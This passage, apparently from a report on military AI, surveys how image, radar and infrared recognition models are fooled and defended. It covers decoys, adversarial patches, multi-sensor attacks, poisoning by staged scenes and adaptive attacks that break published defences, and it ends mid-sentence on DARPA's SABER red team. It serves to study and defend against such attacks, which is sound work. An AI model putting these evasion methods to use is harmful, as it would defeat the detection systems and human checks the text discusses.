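The decoys on the road work only if the defender's sensors detect them but can't tell they are fake. Analysts disagree about how AI will change this. Scharre expects forces to have more trouble hiding because AI can process so much information. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told CBS News that the US military is already finding it much harder to conceal its activities.

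The best argument for transparency is that a deception has to fool every sensor that sees it. If a decoy fools each sensor 95 percent of the time, and the sensors' errors are independent, it will fool all five of five sensors 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵), but all 20 of 20 sensors only 36 percent of the time. Software can compare 20 sources for every vehicle in a region, which analysts could never do, and it can search old images for the vehicle's past. A real tank battalion probably came from a depot by rail and receives fuel every few days, while a battalion of inflatables has no such history unless someone fakes that too. Some things, such as an aircraft carrier more than 300 metres long, are too big to hide.

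Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has argued the opposite for years. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) propose using AI to plan deceptions that add to the fog of war, the uncertainty commanders face. American planners had wanted an all-seeing view of the battlefield for decades, but it seemed to Geist and Blumenthal that "technologies of misdirection are winning".

Planning software could help an attacker build more convincing decoys. If officers design a decoy unit by hand and it passes as real on each of five independent sensors 80 percent of the time, it will pass on all five only 33 percent of the time. If software matches the decoy's radio traffic to its heat, tracks and movements, and this raises the rate for each sensor to 95 percent, the decoy will pass on all five 77 percent of the time. The attacker can also gain time without being believed, if the defender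 can't tell which of four battalions is real and waits for better pictures.

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) takes a position between these two. It concludes that AI will make enemy forces easier to find by quickly combining data from a growing number of sensors. But according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, it also finds that armies can keep the contest between hiding and finding open with countermeasures, including AI that organises sophisticated deceptions. This would take new methods and money, and the study recommends that the United States invest in AI tools for deception and expect opponents to adapt. Geist is one of the study's seven authors, so it is not independent support for Geist's earlier argument. The study is also described as a preliminary assessment, and it rests on a conceptual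 framework, not on measurements of how often deceptions succeed.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021) says AI will mainly be useful in war for "find and fool", because it is better and faster than people at picking objects out of a cluttered background but is also easy to deceive. The Chinese army appears to be preparing for both. Its troops learn to change how their vehicles look to enemy sensors, and its leaders drill their own teams to notice when their machines are wrong, according to Defense One. Deception can also help an army find targets. At Kotlyne, a false radio call brought hidden soldiers out in front of a drone.

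The evidence for transparency is strongest for large objects in the open, such as aircraft parked at known bases, and much weaker for an opponent's plans, as Beijing's surprise over Venezuela suggests. An attacker also rarely needs to stay hidden for long. The decoys on the two roads succeed if they fool the defender until the reserve has gone too far to get back in time, even if the defender's software identifies them all by evening.

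## How well can a model be hardened against attack?

Retraining a model after an enemy has exploited a weakness comes too late for that battle, so a defender would rather have a model that withstands attacks nobody has seen yet. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) likens the two approaches to ways of driving in fog. An adaptive driver checks how thick the fog is and adjusts the lights. A robust driver always keeps to a low speed, which requires no information about the fog but lengthens every journey, even on clear days. Similarly, hardened models usually make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them.

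### Training on attacked pictures

The best-established defence is adversarial training. It first alters each training picture to make the loss as large as possible, then adjusts the weights *w* to reduce the loss on the altered pictures:

minimise over *w* the average of [ the maximum over *d* of loss(*f(x + d; w)*, *y*) ]

Here *d* is the change to the picture, and no pixel may change by more than a fixed limit *e*. The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the defender solves the minimization outside them.

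For a real network, nobody can calculate the maximum exactly, so the program approximates it with several steps of the gradient method. *ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained radar models this way, using ten steps of two brightness levels each and limiting the total change to eight levels out of 255. Each step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with ten of them takes roughly 11 times as much computing as ordinary training. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some newer methods need little more computing than ordinary training because they reuse the gradient calculations.

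For the toy tank detector, the maximum is easy to calculate, because the worst attack lowers the score by *e* times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. The original weights add up to 100, so a change of 0.01 per pixel lowered the score by 1, which was enough to hide the tank. Suppose adversarial training produces a model that uses only the 500 pixels showing the gun barrel and tracks, each with a weight of +0.04 or −0.04. This model also gives the tank a score of 0.8, but its weights add up to only 20. The same attack therefore lowers the score by 0.2, and the model still detects the tank.

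But this model doesn't use the weak evidence in the other 9,500 pixels, so it will miss more tanks whose barrels are behind a tree. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of accuracy of this kind is inherent and doesn't just result from poor training methods.

### The price in accuracy

*RobustBench* is a public ranking of defended image models. It tests them with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some using the model's gradients and others only querying it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking with undefended ones. The table gives the most robust model on each of three image collections. CIFAR-10 is the one RAND used, CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of equally tiny pictures, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger photographs.

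| Collection | Largest change per pixel | Best undefended model, no attack | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels of 255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels of 255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels of 255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest models in the ranking date from 2024, so a current one might do better. Part of the gap also exists because the best undefended models differ in design from the hardened ones. When Bunzel compared models of the same or similar design, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 17.5 points on average, depending on the test.

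Whether this is worth paying depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose an undefended model gets every attacked picture wrong, and a share *q* of all pictures are attacked. On CIFAR-10, the two error rates are:

undefended: 0.005(1 − *q*) + *q*

robust: 0.064(1 − *q*) + 0.247*q*

The robust and standard models make equally many mistakes when *q*, the share of attacked pictures, is about 7 percent. On ImageNet, the figure is about 16 percent. Below these levels, the robust model makes more mistakes overall. An army searching satellite images looks mostly at fields and civilian traffic, so its share of attacked pictures could easily be lower. However, the calculation counts all mistakes equally, and one missed missile launcher may matter more than a hundred misidentified lorries.

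Robust accuracy also depends on how much the attacker can change the input. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small adversarially trained model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47, 33, 22 and 11 percent at four increasing limits on that change, and the last figure is close to random guessing. Researchers are still improving robustness, but the gains tend to be modest. An add-on described in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) raised another small model's robust accuracy by 5 points but lowered its ordinary accuracy somewhat.

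### A guarantee with a small radius

Adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger attack won't succeed. Randomised smoothing does, within limits. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each one, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than a certified radius *R* can alter that answer:

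*R* = (*s*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the noise, *pA* is the probability of the most common answer and *pB* that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If *s* is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the model answers "tank" on 90 percent of the noisy copies and "truck" on the other 10 percent, then

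*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and an attacker who alters the picture moves the whole cloud. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between "tank" and "truck", like the toy detector's. If 90 percent of the cloud lies on the tank side, the original picture is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, or 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64, and the attacker has to move it that far before half the copies cross.

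The size of a change, for comparison with *R*, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1, which is outside the guarantee. The faint attack on the toy detector is also outside it, because 10,000 pixel changes of 0.01 also give a size of 1.

A coat of paint is much further outside the radius. Suppose a truck fills 50 by 50 pixels, each with three colour values, and new paint changes each value by 0.5. The size of the change is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is 68 times the radius. The model may still recognise the truck, but the guarantee doesn't cover a change this large.

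Smoothing is also slow. In *ARMOR*, a paper on aerial detectors that shares its name with the radar work, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) call it impractical because it needs thousands of runs per frame. Even at 1,000 runs per frame, video at 30 frames a second would require 30,000 runs every second, which is more than a small drone can do.

Other certified defences deal with patches directly. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which can prove for some objects that no patch within its assumptions will hide them, and which reduces ordinary performance by less than 1 percent. But such proofs depend on assumptions about the size and number of patches (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, 2025), so they don't cover an enemy who paints the whole truck.

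### Cleaning the picture first

Some defences process the picture before it reaches the model, without changing the model itself. JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking photo files, discards fine detail and can remove faint changes along with it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it worked well against patches of random dots but hardly at all against computed patches. The designers of those patches had made them smooth so that the pattern would survive printing and distance, which left little fine detail for compression to remove.

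In 2022, Zhang and colleagues at RAND took a more drastic step and shuffled the pixels of every picture in a fixed, secret order before training and using the model. Attacks designed without the secret order became much less effective, but the model's accuracy fell by 20 percent because shuffling breaks up the patterns among neighbouring pixels that image models rely on. The order would also have to be stored on every drone that used it, where an enemy might find it.

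The RAND team also recommended enlarging and shrinking each picture, running a model suited to each size and comparing the results. They thought a patch was extremely unlikely to fool the models at every size. That may be too optimistic, since attackers already design patches to work over a range of sizes. Their alternative, a single model that can recognise a vehicle from very few pixels, is more convincing, because the enemy would need an enormous pattern to fool it.

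### Finding the patch

A patch is often conspicuous, so software can try to find it and cover it up. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 patch defences using 94 kinds of patch and 94,000 pictures of people. Without a defence, the patches reduced the detectors' average precision to 31 out of 100. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76.

PAD takes around 30 seconds per picture, in which time a video camera would record another 900 frames. NutNet, which is among the faster defences, was only average at locating patches, but it restored detection slightly better than NAPGuard, which was the best at locating them. A defence that marks the exact outline of a patch is therefore not necessarily the most useful.

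The team also printed 30 patches and photographed them from three to nine metres away. The defences scored 30 to 50 percent lower when the patch faced the camera than at other angles. A drone camera pointed straight down at a patch on a roof would have a similarly direct view, although from much further away.

PAD did worse on cars seen from above. In one of Wang and colleagues' pictures, PAD found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed both cars. Even when PAD finds a patch, covering it doesn't restore the part of the roof beneath it.

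### Spare models and combined models

An army that fears an enemy has stolen its model could switch to another one, so that attacks designed for the stolen model would work less well. Zhang and colleagues split their training pictures into three parts and trained a separate model on each, intending to put one into service and keep the other two in reserve.

Each of the three models was trained on only a third of the pictures, which made it weaker. Under a black-box attack, each was right 10 to 12 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for one model trained on all the pictures. The full model was right 8 percent of the time when the attacker had its weights, so switching to a spare after a theft would have gained 2 to 4 percentage points. But the army would have used a weaker model every day before the theft. The RAND team thought splitting the data this way might be advisable only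 when theft was very likely. An army could instead train every spare on all its data, though the spares would then probably share more weaknesses.

Combining models is more promising than keeping them in reserve. An ensemble runs several models at once and merges their answers. One ensemble, MixedNUTS, combines a robust model with an ordinary one. Of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared under the eight-level limit, it lost the least ordinary accuracy, scoring 4.3 points below the best undefended model. But an attacker who knows about an ensemble can attack all its members together, much as GeoThreat averaged over five substitutes. An average of five detectors similar to the toy detector would still be a single sum of weighted pixels, so the gradient method would work on it as before.

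### Attackers who know the defence

Many defences have passed their developers' tests and then failed against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to the nearest of eight brightness levels before the model receives it. Rounding usually removes a tiny change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero and the gradient method fails. This makes the defence seem effective, but the model is still vulnerable. An attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step didn't exist, make a somewhat larger change and check the result on the complete system.

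In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples the year before.

Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences, even though the developers had tried to test them this way. AutoAttack, released the same year, made weak tests easier to catch. When its creators ran it on more than 50 defended models, most turned out to be over 10 points less robust than first reported, according to *Auto-ART* (2026). But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so a defence could be tuned to resist it. The people who run the ranking based on AutoAttack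 also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

This keeps happening partly because a failed attack is poor evidence of safety. The model may be robust, or its developers may have stopped looking for weaknesses too soon. They have little incentive to keep trying to break their own work. A real attacker can study the finished defence before choosing a method, and AI agents have made that work easier.

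Adaptive attacks could also substantially bypass the patch defences that Zheng and colleagues compared, although defences that used complex or random processing, or relied on features common to all patches, held up relatively well. In 2025, researchers tested twelve published defences for language models against adaptive attackers, and most of those failed too.

These results are a worst case for a model on a guarded server, but a reasonable forecast for one on a drone that the enemy can capture.

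### Recent work on overhead pictures

Adversarial training on faint pixel changes may give little protection against a patch, which changes a small area a great deal. Li and colleagues therefore trained detectors on both kinds of change together. They let patches on each object change by almost any amount and the rest of the picture by up to four brightness levels. Simply training on larger patches had made the models less robust, possibly because the patches hid too much of the object. Against one kind of clothing designed to hide people, their detector had an average precision of 60, about 30 points higher than earlier defences. The test used pictures of people, which are very different from images taken by aircraft and satellites.

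For overhead pictures, the best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' method, ARMOR. They had 780 training pictures of one street from a fixed camera, too few for many other defences. In some training pictures, ARMOR blacks out everything outside the boxes that people have already drawn around the cars, so that the model learns to rely on the car and not the road. It also pastes patches of random dots onto the cars, so that the model learns to recognise a car even with something on its roof.

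The table gives the detectors' average confidence in a car. The usual threshold for a detection is 0.5.

| Detector | No patch | Patch designed without knowledge of the defence | Patch designed against this detector | Printed patch on a real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on this street | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary training on this street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

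The printed patch worked far better against the undefended detector than the patches in RAND's drone footage did, so hiding a car from an overhead camera is possible under some conditions. ARMOR worked on a real car, which is encouraging for the defender, but the printed patch was designed without knowledge of ARMOR. The team tested patches designed to defeat ARMOR only by pasting them into pictures.

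They then tried to strengthen that attack by changing one part at a time. Starting the calculation from a random pattern instead of an existing patch reduced ARMOR's average confidence from 0.62 to 0.48, just below the threshold. More effort might have reduced it further.

ARMOR also did worse than ordinary training when motion blurred the toy cars. Without a patch, its confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary detector. It had learned to rely heavily on how a car looks, and none of the cars it trained on were blurred. A drone looking for moving trucks would often face this problem.

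Radar models have improved too, but only against digital attacks. Wickramasinghe and colleagues adversarially trained three models on MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles. The most accurate was right 97.6 percent of the time without an attack and 75.7 percent under attack. Another was less accurate without an attack, at 94.8 percent, but more accurate under attack, at 83.8 percent. Undefended models have exceeded 99 percent on MSTAR when not under attack.

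Another test of adversarial training used radar pictures of ships, with five classes and only 500 training pictures. The best result was 54.5 percent without an attack and 42.4 percent with one. Adversarial training can't make up for a shortage of data, and radar data is often secret or expensive.

Robust models need not be too large for a satellite or a drone. The team made one model 18 times smaller while losing only 2.3 points of robust accuracy on MSTAR. However, the tests only included attacks that changed each pixel of the finished radar picture by at most eight levels. Other attacks can exceed that limit. A metal reflector can turn a dark spot white, and Zhang and colleagues' SRAW-Attack can make larger changes to individual pixels by warping the picture.

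Comparable results for hardened infrared detectors are hard to find, while new attacks continue to appear. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) proposes a patch with smooth hot and cold shapes that are easier to manufacture than fine patterns. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes a patch whose surface can change how much heat it radiates to suit the scene, so it could later look different from the photographs a defender used to train a model.

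### Working out who is attacking

A defender might also learn about an attacker from the attacks they have observed. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) describes an attacker by what they believe about the model, what changes they can make, and what they want the model to do. It searches for a combination of these for which the attacker's best possible attacks would closely match the observed ones. The defender can then train the model against this inferred attacker.

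The team proved that for simple linear models, a defender can't work out from an attack alone what the attacker believes about the model, what resources it has, and what its goal is. Whatever the defender assumes about any two of these, some version of the third will explain the attack. Suppose an enemy has painted only the left side of its trucks. It may think the model ignores the right side, it may have run out of paint, or it may want to hide the trucks from only one direction.

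SHERLOC often inferred a description of the attacker that reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly but did not match the real attacker. In artificial tests on linear models with two inputs, it recovered the attacker's capabilities exactly. With 16 inputs, it closed only 7 percent of the gap between its starting guess and a perfect answer. It recovered more about the attacker's aims and capabilities when the models were more complicated. But it recovered only about half of the attacker's beliefs, even after observing 5,000 attacks.

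Even when the answers were wrong, training against the imagined attacker generally gave 90 to 100 percent of the benefit of training against the real one. This makes sense, because two attackers who do the same thing require much the same defence. But the benefit was small. On a collection of handwritten digits, even perfect knowledge of the attacker raised the average probability the model assigned to the correct answer by only 6.5 percentage points.

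Choi and colleagues tested models that take at most 30 input values, whereas even a small picture of a truck has thousands. SHERLOC also needs both the original input and the attacked one, and it assumes the defender knows the general form of the attack. In a war, the defender might have old photographs of the same type of truck, but would seldom have one of the same scene without the paint.

The defender also has to notice the attack. Zhang and colleagues at RAND expected this to be the least predictable step in responding, since it depends on luck and on how often people make spot checks. The attacks a defender collects will mostly be those that failed or that someone discovered later. If the enemy has found a pattern that hides its trucks completely, SHERLOC will have no examples of it.

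## Can the wider system catch what the model misses, even under enemy pressure?

Even a well-hardened model can miss a truck, and then another sensor or a person has to find it. Zhang and colleagues at RAND put much of their hope in extra sensors, because a printed patch that fools a camera doesn't affect a radar or a radio receiver.

### Putting it to a vote

The simplest way to combine sensors is a majority vote. Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each miss 10 percent of enemy vehicles, and the system reports a vehicle when at least two of them detect it. If their errors are independent, the share of vehicles the system misses is

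3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three sensors each miss 10 percent of vehicles and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the misses to about 3 percent. But sensors often fail for the same reason. A truck parked in a garage with its radio off is invisible to all three. If such trucks account for half of each sensor's misses, the vote misses 5.8 percent of vehicles, about twice as many as with independent errors. An opponent who can fool any two sensors can also defeat the vote, because the system then ignores the third sensor's correct report.

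The defender could instead report a vehicle whenever any one sensor detects it. An opponent trying to hide would then have to fool all three, but a decoy would have to fool only one. Ordinary false alarms would rise too. If each sensor wrongly reports 1 percent of harmless objects, this rule produces a false alarm for about 3 percent of them, compared with 0.03 percent for a majority vote. An opponent who learns which rule the system uses can choose accordingly between hiding and building decoys.

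### The Uber crash

Zhang and colleagues use a civilian accident to show how badly software can combine data from its sensors. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. According to RAND's reading of the official investigation, the camera did not detect the woman until two seconds before impact. Two of the three sensors failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed.

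The software had detected something much earlier. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and in the last 5.6 seconds it changed the woman's label at least six times. With each change it discarded her track, the record of where she had been. That record could have shown where she was heading, since a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers almost eight metres in 5.6 seconds. The software also assumed that anything labelled "other" would stay still. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and the investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

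A military system with the same flaw would be easy to exploit. In RAND's desert test, one model often labelled the Jeep a building. If its label had flipped between "building" and "vehicle", software like Uber's would have lost track of the Jeep each time. An adversary could therefore benefit from a patch that only made the label unstable, even if the model detected the vehicle in every frame.

RAND's recommended alternative resembles a multi-hypothesis tracker, which keeps a running list of objects and tries to match each new detection to one of them, whatever its label. A truck driving at 36 kilometres an hour should be ten metres further down the road a second later, so a detection there is probably the same truck, even if the model now labels it a building. When the match is uncertain, the tracker keeps several explanations and drops those that later reports contradict. If a real launcher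 and a decoy enter a tunnel and only one comes out, the tracker has to keep both possibilities open until other evidence shows which one it is.

### Attacks on several sensors at once

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used one object to attack both the camera and the lidar on self-driving cars. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly affects a lidar, so they changed the object's shape, which alters both the laser returns and the camera image. One of their objects was a traffic cone that looked slightly worn or broken. When Zhang and colleagues wrote in December 2022 that adversarial attacks were "currently limited to a single modality", meaning one kind of sensor, the claim was already out of date.

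In tests on recorded driving data, the objects went undetected more than 91 percent of the time. A real car's lidar failed to detect a printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene with both sensors, the success rate was 85 to 90 percent across 20 positions. Cao and colleagues had full knowledge of the software, but their objects also worked about 75 percent of the time on fusion software they weren't designed for.

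The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a later attack, from 2022, that defeated eight perception programs, including ones that combine camera and lidar, by sending false laser returns to the lidar alone. It also lists a 2024 attack in which a single object fooled camera, lidar and radar together. However, *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars and found that most targeted one sensor and that real-world testing was limited. The paper's own attack, which combines an infrared laser with false lidar returns to create phantom objects, has been tested only in simulation.

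RAND's claim is therefore wrong in general, but it holds up better for the combination RAND had in mind, which was an airborne camera, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted radio. None of these attacks targets all three, and it would be hard for one object to fool them all, because the camera responds to colour, the radar to shape and material, and the receiver to whatever the crew transmits. But the combination protects mainly against hiding. It is less useful against decoys, because a builder can paint an inflatable tank, add a reflector and put a radio inside without computing anything.

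Cameras and infrared sensors are a more vulnerable pair, because a single surface affects both. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, build patches from materials that give off different amounts of heat radiation at the same temperature. The power a surface radiates per unit area is

*j* = *ε* × *σ* × *T*⁴

where *T* is its absolute temperature, *σ* is a constant and *ε* is its emissivity, a property of the material. Industrial ceramic has an emissivity of about 0.90 and polished aluminium about 0.15. The ceramic therefore radiates six times as much as aluminium at the same temperature, on a cold morning or a hot afternoon, and a patch made of both shows a pattern in infrared without any power source. A coating can give the aluminium a different colour for the ordinary camera.

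Huang and colleagues tested the patches only in simulation, and their formula leaves out reflected heat. A surface that emits less heat reflects more of the heat around it. If the patch and its surroundings are equally warm, the reflection makes up the difference and the pattern disappears. The pattern should show up well under a cold, clear sky.

CamoShift, an attack that separates a vehicle's infrared image from its visible one, is less ready for battlefield use than its results on drone images suggest. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, the researchers erased the vehicle from the infrared image, filled in the background and pasted the vehicle back up to 48 pixels away. They meant this to represent the mismatch that different exposure times cause when something is moving, but an opponent on the ground has no obvious way to produce that mismatch on demand.

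An enemy may find it easier to jam one sensor than to fool two. Fusion models, which combine data from several sensors, are usually trained with all of that data present and can do badly when some of it is missing. *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical–SAR Object Detection* (2026) describes a detector that combines photographs with radar images and is designed to cope when either is missing. In that situation, it scored up to 41.6 points higher in mean average precision than other methods. A gap that large suggests some fusion models depend on having both sensors much more than their buyers might assume.

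### Where the data came from

A defender can also check where a picture or report came from. A camera can give each picture a digital signature, a code computed from the pixels and a secret key. If someone alters a pixel on the way to the model, the signature no longer matches the picture. This would expose a GeoThreat-style change to an army's own satellite picture, unless the intruder had also stolen the key. Signatures don't help against decoys, because an unaltered photograph of an inflatable tank would still pass the check.

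Records of origin also help prevent double counting. If software can trace three reports to one enemy officer, it can count them as one and avoid treating a 9 percent chance as 91 percent. If the conclusion about the Chinese merchant ship had been permanently labeled as a chatbot's, someone might have checked it before aircraft took off.

Often nobody knows where open-source information came from. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) expects AI agents to fill the internet with false posts, pictures and news. He argues that the US military needs both software that detects fakes and ground truth, meaning what people have observed for themselves. Soldiers now mostly collect data points for others to interpret. Krohley wants soldiers and researchers in the field to write structured assessments that go directly into AI systems.

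Krohley, who runs a consultancy, is mainly concerned with understanding civilian societies, but his advice also applies to tanks. A scout who walks up to an inflatable tank will soon realize it is fake. Scouts are scarce, though, and checking in person can be dangerous. The Russians at Kotlyne did what he recommends and sent men to check the trench, which gave them away.

### People who check

People can check some of a system's outputs much more easily than others. If a model labels an object in a picture as a tank, an officer can look at the picture. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) points out that no such check exists for a plan or a forecast of the enemy's intentions. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was good, because the best available plan can fail and a plan that rested on a coincidence can succeed. Pfaff warns that officers then judge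 the output largely by whether it fits their experience, which can reinforce the biases that a deceiver exploits.

Review takes time, and armies buy this software to save time. At an exercise in Morocco in May 2026, a US officer told CBS News (2026) that a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier had taken three minutes. A person still approved the target, but while three minutes may be enough to look at a photograph, it is hardly enough to request another from a different angle.

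AI systems can also produce more than people have time to check. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in US Air Force experiments in 2025, two AI systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battle problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute each, reading them all would take a person more than 100 hours. The systems ranked their solutions, so officers could read just the top few, but then nobody would have checked the ranking.

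MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that US Army Cyber Command staff check the work of their AI agents every day and retrain them when necessary. The command plans to let the agents do more on their own as they prove reliable, but a patient opponent could behave normally until the checks became less frequent. Software can't easily take over the checking, because an AI agent that guards a network is another target. An official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) said that vulnerable agents "roaming around" would leave the Army worse off.

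### Working without the software

A headquarters that stops trusting its software needs another way to work that its staff have already practised. The 18th Airborne Corps' 20 targeting staff could handle only about 1 percent of the work they do with Maven if they went back to the methods of 2003. A useful fallback plan would therefore specify in advance which work is most important.

Staff can usually limit the role of a deceived model without switching everything off. If the enemy has learned to fool the camera model, they can ignore its reports and keep using the radar, or use the software only to sort pictures while people make every identification. Exercises could rehearse this by corrupting one data feed without warning and timing how long staff take to notice. The exercises should also establish who has the authority to withdraw a model during a battle. *AI and autonomy in contested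 operations* (Daniels, 2026), an Atlantic Council report, lists unclear authority over AI systems among the problems the US military has to fix.

### The repair cycle

Once a deception has worked, the defender has to notice it, collect examples, retrain the model, test it and distribute the new version. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side had to recognise quickly that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a replacement. They estimate that developing a countermeasure to an attack on AI takes days to weeks, updating the software takes hours, and training people takes weeks. They say the time needed to notice the attack varies widely.

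Decoys are easier to notice than hidden targets, because each decoy that fools the model leaves a false report that engineers can use for retraining. A successfully hidden target leaves no report, but the defender can look for it by sending people or other sensors to places the model marked as empty. If 2 percent of those places contain a hidden vehicle, ten checks a day will take five days on average to find the first one. If only 0.2 percent do, it will take 50 days. Analysts may mistake the first find for an ordinary error, but once they recognise a new disguise, they can search old pictures for it.

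RAND considers it often trivial to retrain a model against a known attack. But Schuyler Moore gave six months as an example for bombers covered in tyres, and Ukrainian researchers need four to six months to counter a changed drone. RAND's figures are estimates, not measurements, and they describe a software patch for one specific attack, whereas the Ukrainian figure covers whole drones. An army that already has the pictures, the labels and a working test procedure might retrain a model in days, but not if it first has to hire a labelling contractor.

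An enemy who knows that the defender retrains its model on battlefield images can also poison the training data by staging scenes for the defender to photograph. For example, it could paint civilian buses with the same stripes as its military trucks.

Testing is hard when examples are scarce. Suppose engineers have 40 pictures of a new disguise, train on 20 and test on the other 20. If the new model gets 18 right, its measured accuracy is 90 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be between 68 and 99 percent. The engineers also have to check that the new model still recognises everything the old one did. A commander losing vehicles every day may reasonably accept less testing than engineers in a peacetime laboratory would.

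### Jamming and weak links

Daniels advises US forces to assume that most future operations will take place where connections are poor or absent. RAND's figure of "hours" for a software update depends heavily on those connections. A small detector of 20 megabytes takes about four and a half hours to send over a link that carries 10,000 bits a second. If jamming blocks the link 90 percent of the time, the transfer takes almost two days. Units can instead load the new model onto a drone by cable before launch. This works well for cheap drones that leave from a workshop, but poorly for a ship or a ground robot that has been away for weeks.

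Evidence of the deception has to travel the other way. One minute of ordinary compressed video, at 5 million bits a second, would take more than eight hours to send over the same weak link. Granted's *DARPA & Defense* (2026), on a site about research funding, describes a DARPA call for software that cuts a small drone's video transmissions by 90 to 99 percent while keeping what the operator needs. A 99 percent cut would shorten the transfer to about five minutes. But the software must select what to keep on board the drone, before anything is sent. If it misidentifies a disguised truck as a bush and leaves it out, headquarters will never receive the picture that would reveal the mistake.

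The same call allows the onboard computer only two watts, less than many household light bulbs use. Every safeguard has to share that power. A computer that can run one detector on at most 30 frames a second could run three different detectors on only ten frames a second each. Larger aircraft have more power to spare, but expendable drones carry the smallest computers.

Jamming removes the independent evidence that would expose a deception. If the camera shows an empty road and the enemy is jamming the radar, the system can't use the radar to check the camera. The jamming may be a clue that something is on the road, unless the enemy also jams empty roads.

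### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. GARD, or Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, looked for defences against broad categories of attack, because existing defences tended to stop only particular ones. DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's web page, lists four products:

- Armory, software for running repeatable tests of defences.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of attack and defence tools.
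- APRICOT, a set of pictures for studying physical patches.
- A Google self-study course containing simple defences for people to practise on.

According to DARPA (2021), Armory lets researchers alter a scenario to test whether a defence still works, and the toolbox covers evasion, poisoning and extraction. *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (DefenseScoop, March 2024) reported that DARPA had passed defences from GARD to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. GARD made defences easier to test, but the modest scores of hardened models since then show that it did not produce a defence that stops every attack.

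Almost all attacks have taken place in laboratories, so DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground vehicles and drones in realistic conditions. The team may combine physical tricks, adversarial examples, hacking and jamming. DARPA's *SABER* page says that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

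The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for attacks on ground vehicles, nine for attacks on drones and two to finish. In the ground exercise, the defenders try to make a vehicle drive itself across rough terrain as fast as possible, and the red team tries to slow it down. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

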